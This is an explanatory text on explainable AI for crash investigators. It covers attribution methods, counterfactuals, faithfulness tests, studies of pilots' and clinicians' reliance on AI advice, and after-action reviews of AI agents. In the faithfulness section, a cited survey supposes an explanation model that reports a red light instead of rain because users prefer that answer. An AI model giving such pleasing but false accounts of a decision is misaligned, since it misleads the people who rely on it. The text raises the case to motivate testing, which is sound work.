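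A saliency map can also help investigators decide which part of the training set-up to check. When Greydanus and colleagues examined an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man poorly, they found that it was not tracking the ghosts. This led them to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero for being caught. A person would assume that being caught is bad, but the reward did not directly penalize it.

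### Feature attribution

Many decisions depend on a list of readings rather than an image. Feature attribution gives each reading a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known version is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

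Suppose investigators rerun the invented landing with and without the delay, and with and without the tailwind, keeping everything else the same. After each run, they record the margin by which continuing beats going around.

| | No tailwind | Actual tailwind |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 2 | −3 |
| 50 minutes late | 15 | 12 |

The delay's contribution depends on whether they add it before or after the tailwind. Without the tailwind, the delay raises the margin by 13 points, from 2 to 15. With the tailwind, it raises the margin by 15 points, from −3 to 12. The delay's Shapley value is the average, 14. The tailwind lowers the margin by 5 on an on-time flight and by 3 on a late one, so its Shapley value is −4. Adding 14 and −4 to the starting margin of 2 gives the actual margin of 12.

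With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. For input i out of n inputs:

φ_i = Σ w(S) × (v(S with i) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v is the model's output when only the inputs in a given set have their actual values. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so in practice methods such as SHAP estimate the result. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only the Shapley value has three properties they consider desirable: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit does not fall if the model changes to depend on it more.

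Investigators can conclude from these figures that the delay pushed the agent strongly towards continuing, compared with an ordinary flight. They should be careful with the −4 for the tailwind, because it is an average and the tailwind had less effect when the flight was late. That difference could be the fault they are looking for, and they would only see it in the four separate margins. The figures also don't show what caused the overrun, because they describe how the model responds to its inputs, not how an aircraft behaves on a wet runway.

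### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to act otherwise. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They designed such explanations for people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The explanations describe how the decision depended on outside facts, so nobody has to understand how the model works internally.

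The table of four margins already contains a counterfactual explanation for the landing. If the flight had been on time, the agent would have gone around, because the margin would have been −3. Removing the tailwind would not have changed the decision. Further reruns might find the delay at which the decision changes, and show that the agent would have gone around if the flight had been less than ten minutes late. This kind of explanation is close to what investigators want from a pilot, and they can check it by running the model again.

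There is usually more than one counterfactual, though. The agent might also have gone around with five more knots of tailwind. Wachter and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change that alters the outcome, but somebody has to decide whether five knots is a smaller change than forty minutes. They add that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one alone. For a crash investigation, the most useful counterfactual is probably the one that points to a remedy. Few pilots would accept that a late flight should land on a runway where a punctual one would go around, so the delay deserves more attention than the wind.

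A counterfactual about the agent's decision does not show that the aircraft would have been safe, because it might have gone around and then overrun the runway on the second attempt. Rerunning the agent with changed inputs may also describe a flight that could not have happened. If investigators set the tailwind to zero but leave the aircraft's speed over the ground unchanged, the readings become inconsistent, and the agent's response to them may mean little.

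### Predicted futures

Some agents choose actions by predicting what would happen next, so investigators can compare those predictions with the recorders' data. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, built one for a custom game in StarCraft II, in which each side buys units that attack the other's bases. The agent starts from the current state and quickly ranks the possible actions. For the most promising ones, it predicts the opponent's replies and the resulting states, then repeats the process from those states. When it stops, it estimates the value of each final state and picks the action that works out best against a strong opponent. These predictions form a branching diagram called a search tree. The researchers' display starts with five actions, each followed by the opponent's most effective reply and the predicted result.

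A chess program can calculate the result of a move exactly from the rules, but this agent had to learn how its game unfolds, so its predictions could be wrong. People who used the display in the researchers' studies showed that some were. In the landing example, suppose the agent had predicted that the aircraft would stop with 300 metres of runway left. The flight recorder shows where the aircraft touched down and how quickly it slowed. If the aircraft landed in the predicted place but slowed much less quickly than predicted, the agent's model of wet runways was probably at fault. If the agent had instead correctly predicted the overrun and continued anyway, investigators should examine the values it gave to the outcomes.

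The tree does not explain everything, because a neural network estimates the values of the final states, and those estimates are as opaque as any other neural network output. The agent also ranks the actions before it searches, so it may never have examined the one investigators care about. If going around is missing from the tree, they can say that the agent did not predict its consequences, but not that it considered and rejected it. Many agents have no tree. These agents, which Dodge and colleagues call model-free, attach a single value to each action without predicting what will follow.

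### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Reward parts and search trees come from the calculation that produced the decision. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation, so investigators need evidence that it reflects how the decision was made. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains, and a second model trained to explain the car's actions. The second model may learn to report a red light instead of rain, because users expect cars to stop at red lights and prefer that answer.

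*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests saliency methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. The weights hold everything the network learned, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what it learned. A related test retrains the network on data with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods failed these tests, including guided backpropagation. Their maps can still look convincing because they often pick out the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network learned.

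*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. It used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, as did the simpler method that had previously done better than it. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared, and passing it shows only that the map has some connection with what the network learned.

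Another test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes as much as it should. Huber and colleagues used this test and scrambling to compare five saliency methods on agents for four Atari games, and found that the best method depended on the situation. Removing large parts of an image makes it unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change simply because the image is strange. "Remove and retrain" addresses this by training the model again without the removed inputs. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also poses a problem for crash investigators, because the retrained model is not the one involved in the crash.

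Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the explanation method finds it. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's move. Some agents trained with real hints and others with random ones. All reached or passed the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly showed that the agents trained with real hints, unlike the others, depended on the hint pixels. An investigation could commission a similar test on a copy of the landing agent. Success would show that the method can find a cause of that kind, though the method might still be wrong about the crash.

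Investigators can check an attribution for a single decision by removing the factor in question and rerunning the model. If the delay contributed about 14 points, the margin should shrink by roughly that amount without it. This requires access to the model and a recording of its inputs, but very little knowledge of machine learning.

### Why two methods disagree about one decision

Attribution methods often contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered the problem. One had seen two explanations of the same refused loan that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusal. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such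 as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. Crash investigators, who have no AI training, are unlikely to do better without help.

Often neither method is wrong. In the landing example, the delay received 14 points and the tailwind −4, compared with a flight that was on time and had no tailwind. Another analyst might compare the landing with a flight that was just as late but had no tailwind. The delay would then receive 0 and the tailwind −3. The first comparison explains why the agent was more ready to continue than on an ordinary flight, and the second explains why it was less ready than on another late flight. The comparisons answer different questions because they use different foils, in Miller's sense, even if both analysts say they are explaining why the agent continued.

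*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely offer a neutral point of comparison, and that the choice of zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. For example, zero is not a neutral value for height, because it means that the aircraft is on the ground.

Methods also differ in how far they move from the actual case. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of the decision, but define that neighbourhood differently. Suppose the agent's punctuality score stops rising once a flight is half an hour late. Varying the delay by a minute or two around 50 minutes will show no effect, while removing the delay altogether will show a large one. The paper proves that no single method can be best for every neighbourhood.

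Inputs that rise and fall together cause more trouble, as *GRANITE* (2026) shows with a simple mathematical example. Imagine an aircraft with two height sensors that normally agree, and a model that uses only the left one. If an explanation method replaces the right reading with one from another flight, the model's output stays the same and the right sensor gets no credit. But some methods fill in a missing reading from those that remain. When the left reading is missing, they estimate it from the right one, so the right sensor gets credit for a decision in which it played no part. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that some versions of the Shapley value give credit to inputs the model never uses. An investigator who trusted such a figure might send the wrong sensor to the laboratory.

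Investigators also cannot safely explain a substitute model if the manufacturer withholds the real one. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that those with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if they were different types of model. A substitute that made the same landing decisions as the original might still base them on different factors.

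Running several methods and looking for agreement is of limited help. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning not to rely on a single explanation without further checks, but adds that methods can agree and all be wrong. It's more useful to make analysts state their choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for this that includes the reference point and what it means for an input to be present. An investigator could ask about these in ordinary words, with "Compared with what flight?" and "What did you put in place of the missing reading?"

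### Models that people can read

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users cannot be sure which. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may get the reasons wrong. She gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether people will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built to explain the first could imitate its predictions using race, and its users would wrongly conclude that the first model used race too.

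Rudin's alternative is inherently interpretable models, which people can read directly. COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors as input. According to Rudin, a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the results.

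Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma, which any doctor would find odd. The likely reason was that these patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care could have put them in danger. Because the model was interpretable, a doctor could find this fault by looking at one line of a chart, without a separate explanation method.

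Rudin's argument about unavoidable error is strongest against methods that build a second model to imitate the original. It is weaker against a counterfactual obtained by rerunning the original model, because investigators then observe directly what that model does.

The main reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no equally accurate interpretable model. Individual pixels in a camera image mean nothing alone, and interpretable models have not matched neural networks at recognising what such images show. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she believes developers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. She wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and did not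 include landing aircraft by camera.

Aircraft developers may be able to combine an opaque model with readable rules. A neural network could find the runway and estimate how wet it is, and a short set of rules could then determine whether to land. Investigators could check the network's estimates against the recorders and the wreckage, and read the rules directly. The system would perform somewhat worse if the rules needed details that the estimates left out. But developers seem to have little need for an opaque model in decisions such as whether a late flight may accept more risk.

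### Looking inside large models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as closely related to feature attribution, which traces an output to the inputs. Other methods trace the output to the training examples or to components inside the network.

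In a 2025 study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the model they found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step. But they reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

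A crash investigator could not do this work and would have to rely on specialists to label the patterns, but could still use the experiment that tests a label. If specialists claim that a pattern in the landing agent represents a wet runway, they should be able to show that it appears in other wet landings but not in dry ones, and that strengthening it makes the agent go around. A pilot can follow such a demonstration and suggest difficult cases to try, such as a dry runway that shines in low sun.

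Tracing a decision to training examples may be even easier for a domain expert to use, because the expert already knows how to judge the examples. If the agent was landing on a wet runway and the landings that most influenced its decision were all on dry ones, a pilot would see the problem at once. For large models, though, these methods can only estimate which examples mattered, so investigators would want to confirm the finding by testing the agent on wet runways.

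## Do explanations help non-specialists understand an AI and judge when to rely on it?

A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. Researchers look for two benefits: an accurate mental model of the system, and better decisions about when to follow or overrule it. Crash investigators mainly need the first, and pilots who receive advice in flight mainly need the second. People can have either without the other. A pilot might know exactly how a system ranks airports and still accept a bad suggestion during an engine fire. Another might know only that the system performs poorly in fog, yet overrule it at the right moments.

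### Describing an agent and predicting it

In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's mental models of an AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours, so most had some knowledge of the domain.

The participants watched an agent play a simple game in which its tank had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies. Before each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation assigned to their group. One group got saliency maps, another got reward bars (a chart of the agent's decomposed scores), a third got both and a fourth got neither. At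 the end, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these against a list of basic concepts.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = .005). If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in about 1 in 200 experiments. Seeing reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also made a significant difference compared with not seeing them (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps missed the usual significance threshold of .05 (p = .086).

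People also learned different things from the two explanations. Eight participants noticed that the agent overestimated the penalties for damaging its allies. All eight had seen the reward bars, though most people who saw the bars missed this. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

Participants were much less successful at predicting the agent. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved during the session. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. One of these choices depended on the agent's own health, and everyone who had only the reward bars got it wrong.

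Explanations sometimes hindered people. On three decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of these, people without explanations could correctly assume that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both kinds tried to consider everything they had seen. Having both kinds also slowed people by more than the sum of the delays from each kind alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

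The participants had only eight minutes for most decisions, so the experiment cannot show what people would learn from the same displays in a month. But it does give investigators a reason to be careful with a good general description of an AI, because people can correctly say that an agent maximises its future score and still be unable to predict its next action. A crash may result from the kind of choice that surprised the participants.

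Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe the team's next step in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. No combination of explanations had been best for every person and situation, so the team wondered whether the agent was part of the problem. It was model-free, so perhaps it had no coherent model for people to learn. The team therefore built the StarCraft II agent with the search tree and compared it with a model-free agent. Eleven students assessed each agent.

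The students with the search tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on its explanations, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the eleven students with the tree made at least one such remark, as did five of the eleven without it. The group with the tree also reported more faults, nine compared with four. These counts don't show whether the remarks were correct, and a tree gives people more to remark on. The researchers also realised that participants were spending much of their effort working out how to do the assessment, so they developed AAR/AI.

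### How to measure reliance

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a system advises pilots whether to land or divert on 100 flights, and 80 of its recommendations are correct.

| | Pilot follows the advice | Pilot rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct (80 flights) | 72 | 8 |
| Advice is wrong (20 flights) | 12 | 8 |

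The overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the underreliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. With only two options, pilots who reject wrong advice make the right choice, so they are right on 80 flights, the same number as the system would have been without them.

Now suppose the developers add explanations, and the pilots become more willing to follow any advice, good or bad. They accept 79 of the 80 correct recommendations and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. They are now right on 82 flights, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But overreliance has risen from 60% to 85%, because the pilots now follow wrong advice on 17 flights instead of 12. Investigators may have to investigate some of those flights.

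Even this table doesn't show whether any of the 12 pilots who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. To find out, researchers need a comparison group without the AI, or a record of what each person would have decided alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that reveals the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages of the same decision, so researchers can see what the explanation adds.

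Hullman and colleagues have argued that some experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the correct answer, so even an ideally rational person would fail. Accepting wrong advice from an AI in such an experiment is weak evidence of poor judgement.

### What the pooled studies found

The largest reviews of the evidence suggest that explanations usually add little to the benefit of an AI's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between set options. On average, people did better with an AI's advice and explanations than with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with the advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals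 and examples did not differ significantly.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis to look for conditions in which people and AI do better together than either does alone. The earlier meta-analysis had found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. Few of the studies gave people much chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of 30 decisions, and only ten of the 74 included conditions in which participants were told whether they had been right.

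The results differed depending on whether people got feedback. Berger and colleagues measured them in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance as a fraction of the typical spread in scores. When people got explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the combination performed better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

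The negative figure compares people and AI together with whichever did better alone, not with people given the same advice unexplained, so it does not show that explanations did harm. None of the studies deliberately varied whether people got feedback, so the difference may come from something else about the studies that provided it. The pattern still makes sense, because people who find out whether each recommendation was right can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong recommendations. Pilots have few chances to learn this about emergencies, because emergencies are rare and a pilot who diverts to one airport never finds out how landing at another would have gone.

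### Evidence from doctors

Most controlled studies test ordinary volunteers on simple tasks, so studies of professionals are especially relevant, and medicine has many. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one of the four, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after receiving the AI's predictions.

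The gains vary in size, and it isn't always clear what produced them. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with examples chosen to explain the AI's output. In another, doctors' accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they had an AI whose output included saliency maps. The second gain reflects the AI and its explanations together, and Haag's results suggest that the AI's advice may account for most of it.

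The same review found that, in 24 of 33 assessments, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. More trust is an improvement only where the system deserved it. In one of the remaining studies, clinicians trusted the system less because its explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image, and this was arguably the right response. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that studies in that field seldom measured outcomes for clinicians, and warns against treating trust, acceptance and reliance as the same thing.

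Experts can also differ widely in ways that an average doesn't show. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested an AI that estimates the age of a fetus from images. Their three-stage study of ten sonographers measured trust, reliance and performance separately, and found that clinicians varied in all three. An investigation team may have only a few members, so it should not assume that an explanation which helped one of them has helped the rest.

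### Pilots choosing somewhere to land

The closest evidence in aviation comes from studies of diversions, when a crew must choose an airport other than its planned destination. A poor choice can cause a crash. After Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 left Crete for Hanover, its landing gear would not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain decided against landing at nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and came down short of the runway.

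In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues cite this accident as an example of a decision that better support might have prevented. They showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups. One ranked airports and recommended the best. The other made no recommendation but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as an approaching storm. The pilots said they would not trust either system blindly, but they also did not want to spend an emergency working out how far to trust it. They said they prepare for diversions long before anything goes wrong, by carrying extra fuel, keeping a "plan B" and checking that it is still valid. The researchers concluded that a system should support this preparation too.

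Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, based a test on one pilot's experience. He had to divert on the way to Hamburg and chose an airport along his route instead of Hanover, his planned alternate, because he expected half of Hamburg's traffic to go to Hanover. The researchers put 32 professional pilots, one at a time, in a desktop flight simulator and told them that a power cut had closed Hamburg. The AI system's top recommendation was Hanover, which seemed sensible and had good ground connections to Hamburg but was filling up with other diverted flights. The system had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything not shown in its table.

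Each pilot used one of four versions. The first showed only a table of facts about the airports. The second added recommendations and highlighted criteria in yellow if an airport barely met them and in red if it failed them. The third showed highlights throughout the flight but no recommendations, and the fourth added recommendations in an emergency. The table also gives the time pilots saved in another scenario, an engine failure on the way from Geneva to London.

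| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved in the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant (p = .02), and its true size is very uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. The recommendation may also have affected the pilots' thinking less than their choices. Of the seven pilots with only the facts who avoided Hanover, five gave traffic as a reason. The other two preferred Berlin for different reasons and never discussed Hanover in depth. So five of the eight pilots without AI thought of the traffic, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone.

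Those two pilots were among only three in their group who set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first. The researchers call this forward reasoning, from the situation to a decision. Most of the others reasoned backward, starting from the recommended airport and checking it for problems. The system's table could not show them the main problem with Hanover.

Continuous hints caused a different problem. The system highlighted slightly wet runways, including those at Berlin, in red. Pilots without the highlights dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Several pilots with the highlights agreed the runways were fine but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red was why he had looked at Hanover.

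The experiment could not show whether explanations cause overreliance, because every version with recommendations also had the highlights that helped to explain them. The system also used a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand rather than a trained model, although the formula included so many criteria that pilots could not easily see what had produced a ranking. The results still give reason to doubt that expertise protects people from bad advice. These pilots knew far more about diversions than the system's formula captured, yet most of those who saw its recommendation missed a factor that other pilots had raised unprompted.

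### Why a convincing explanation can sell a wrong answer

An explanation can be entirely true even when the answer it supports is wrong. Hanover did have good ground connections and fine weather. A system that lists the factors it considered cannot list the one it lacked, so a fuller explanation of its reasoning can make the case for its answer seem more complete. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) make the related point in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

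People often don't check explanations closely, though it would help if they did. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people, including some domain experts, to trust a system blindly, and suggest that people don't engage with explanations enough to benefit. People who do read them may look mainly for agreement with what they already believe. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a study of clinical decisions in which explanations helped less experienced staff and were useful in ambiguous cases, but also risked confirmation bias.

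The form of the explanation can also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a simulated stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if its explanation used similar past cases than if it used rules or lists of factors. This is worrying for aviation, where pilots learn a great deal from past cases, although trading shares is a very different task. Haag, by contrast, found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to performance on average. The two findings are compatible if examples help when the advice is correct about as much as they hurt when it is wrong.

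An explanation can be wrong even when the AI's advice is good. *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people, found that imperfect explanations affected how much people relied on an AI and how well they performed with it. An expert who finds an obvious error in an explanation has some reason to reject the advice, but the error may lie in the explanation method rather than the model.

### Remedies and what they cost

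The most direct remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues report that this and similar measures, such as a compulsory wait before the recommendation appears, reduce overreliance. However, people dislike these measures and get no help while they decide. In an emergency, the delay could also be dangerous. One pilot said that recommendations already cause a hidden delay, because a crew that wants to decide for itself and also double-check the computer could "need ages to figure it all out".

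Pilots already use a version of this remedy with each other. One captain in the diversion study said he avoids telling his first officer which airport he prefers, because the first officer would probably just agree. If he keeps quiet, the first officer may propose something better or point out his mistake. Several pilots suggested that an AI should give its recommendation only after they had reached their own decision.

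Another remedy is to present evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Miller calls this "evaluative AI", and argues that recommendations take control away from the people who have to decide. For the Hamburg closure, such a system might list good ground connections in favour of Hanover and a longer flight against it. This would encourage pilots to compare options, but the system wouldn't have warned them about the traffic unless it had traffic data. The evidence also takes time to read. In a third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and many of the pilots considered only the first airport on the list, so a balanced account of five airports would have been of little use to them.

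Continuous support is meant to avoid this problem by moving the thinking to a quieter part of the flight. It worked best in the heart-attack scenario, where some pilots had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. Pilots who received hints during the flight and a recommendation afterwards decided about 82 seconds faster than those who received only a recommendation, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .073). The benefit was smaller when the situation no longer matched what pilots had prepared for. During the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared for a quick landing but needed an airport near their destination.

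Zhang and colleagues report that showing an AI's confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on it more appropriately. This takes almost no time, but a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In one experiment, letting people explore an explanation interactively did not reduce overreliance.

Developers can also give the AI a narrower job. Lindvall and colleagues designed a system that directs pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing its estimate of how likely that is. They set it to flag too many areas rather than too few, so pathologists have to look at some harmless tissue, but if they find no tumour in any flagged area, the rest of the image is probably clear. The pathologist still makes every diagnosis. A similar system for pilots might mark clearly unusable airports and let the crew choose among the rest, as some participants in the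 diversion study proposed.

### From the cockpit to the investigation

Crash investigators have months, so they can use some remedies that would take too long in flight. Before they see the AI's explanation, they can write down what the recorders suggest and which factors a competent pilot would have considered, then compare the explanation with their list. If the list includes traffic and the explanation doesn't, they can investigate the omission. Similarly, 17 of the 32 pilots in the diversion study wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, whereas three asked why it had made a particular recommendation.

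Investigators can also get feedback that pilots rarely have. With a working copy of the AI, they can predict what it will do in a slightly different situation, then run it to see whether they were right. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could make explanations more useful, but their participants learned the correct answer to the task, not how the AI would behave. After each prediction, Anderson's participants learned what the agent had done, but they did not improve over 14 decisions. Investigators will therefore probably need many more than 14 trials, and should choose each one to test a specific idea about the AI.

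Findings about whether people accept an AI's advice apply less directly to investigators, because they aren't deciding where to land. They might instead accept the AI's explanation too readily. Unlike participants in these experiments, they also know how the flight ended, and they may find an explanation convincing only because it leads neatly to the crash. None of these studies measured this risk.

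If the AI was advising a crew, the evidence on overreliance also matters when investigators judge the pilots. Six of eight professionals accepted the recommendation of Hanover without thinking of the traffic, so a crew that did the same would not have been unusually careless. Investigators could run a similar test for a real accident, as the NTSB did with its simulator flights after the Hudson landing. They could give two groups of pilots the facts the crew had, but give only one group the AI's advice. If far more pilots in that group repeated the crew's decision, the advice would be one of the causes of the accident, even though a human made the final choice.

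## Can a structured debriefing help domain experts find an AI's faults?

Investigators who plan to write down their expectations before seeing an AI's explanation may forget unless a procedure requires it. Without a procedure, two people may also reach very different verdicts on the same agent merely because they worked differently. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) raise this second concern about assessing AI in general in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*. They had accidents in mind, including self-driving car crashes in which a court must decide whether the driver reacted too slowly or the company supplied defective code. Their team at Oregon State University therefore adapted a debriefing method that the US Army uses on people.

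### From soldiers to AI agents

The Army developed the after-action review (AAR) mainly to give soldiers feedback after training. The leader collects data on the exercise beforehand and opens the session by restating its objectives. The group goes over what the commander intended and, where relevant, what the opposing commander intended. The leader then asks open questions about what happened, encouraging different points of view, until the group agrees on an account. The group then discusses what went wrong and how to do better, and finishes with a plan for future training. Hospitals, fire services and transport organisations have adapted the method. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall.

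Sawyer and Deering summarised the process with the acronym DEBRIEF: define the rules, explain the objectives, benchmark performance, review what was supposed to happen, identify what happened, examine why, and formalise learning. Formalising learning means stating the lessons explicitly so that people can use them. The Oregon State team based AAR/AI on this sequence. AAR/AI has no separate benchmarking step, but it formalises learning both after each decision and at the end. The table shows its seven steps applied to the invented landing on a wet runway.

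| Step | Question | In the landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | The facilitator explains the display, the aircraft and the weather |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What was the AI meant to achieve? | Land safely, on time and without wasting fuel |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen (repeats) | What should happen next? | "It should go around" |
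| 4. Identify what happened (repeats) | What did the AI do? | "It continued" |
| 5. Examine why (repeats) | Why did it do that? | The assessor makes a guess, then studies the AI's explanation |
| 6. Formalise learning from this decision (repeats) | Would you let the AI decide this for you? What would you change? | "Not on a wet runway. Punctuality should count for less" |
| 7. Formalise learning overall | What went well or badly, and what should change? | The assessor sets out when a crew should override the AI |

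A facilitator runs the session, and an assessor who knows the domain answers the questions. The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review. In the first study, assessors also noted anything good, bad or interesting on an index card, so they didn't have to rely on memory later.

The Army's review helps a team share what its members know, whereas AAR/AI helps one person learn about an agent and judge it. An AI agent also usually can't explain its own actions during the review, as soldiers can, so step 5 depends on having some explanation to show the assessor. The Oregon State team used the agent's search tree, which shows the futures the agent predicted.

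Assessors must say what they expect the agent to do before seeing its action and explanation because this prompts them to work out an explanation of their own. Dodge and colleagues cite research in which students who explained material to themselves learned more than students who relied heavily on examples. This step may also protect assessors from the backward reasoning in the diversion study. An assessor who has already written "go around" has to account for the agent choosing differently. One participant said the question made them ask, "was my own decision better?"

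The wording of step 3 needs care because "What should happen next?" can refer to the assessor's own judgement or to what the agent is likely to do. The first study asked what should happen, while the later experiment asked people to predict what the agent would do. Crash investigators would benefit from answering both questions. An agent that acts against a pilot's judgement may have failed, whereas an action the pilot didn't predict means that the pilot's mental model of the agent is wrong or incomplete, even if the action was good.

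### Why Pat needs more than an accuracy figure

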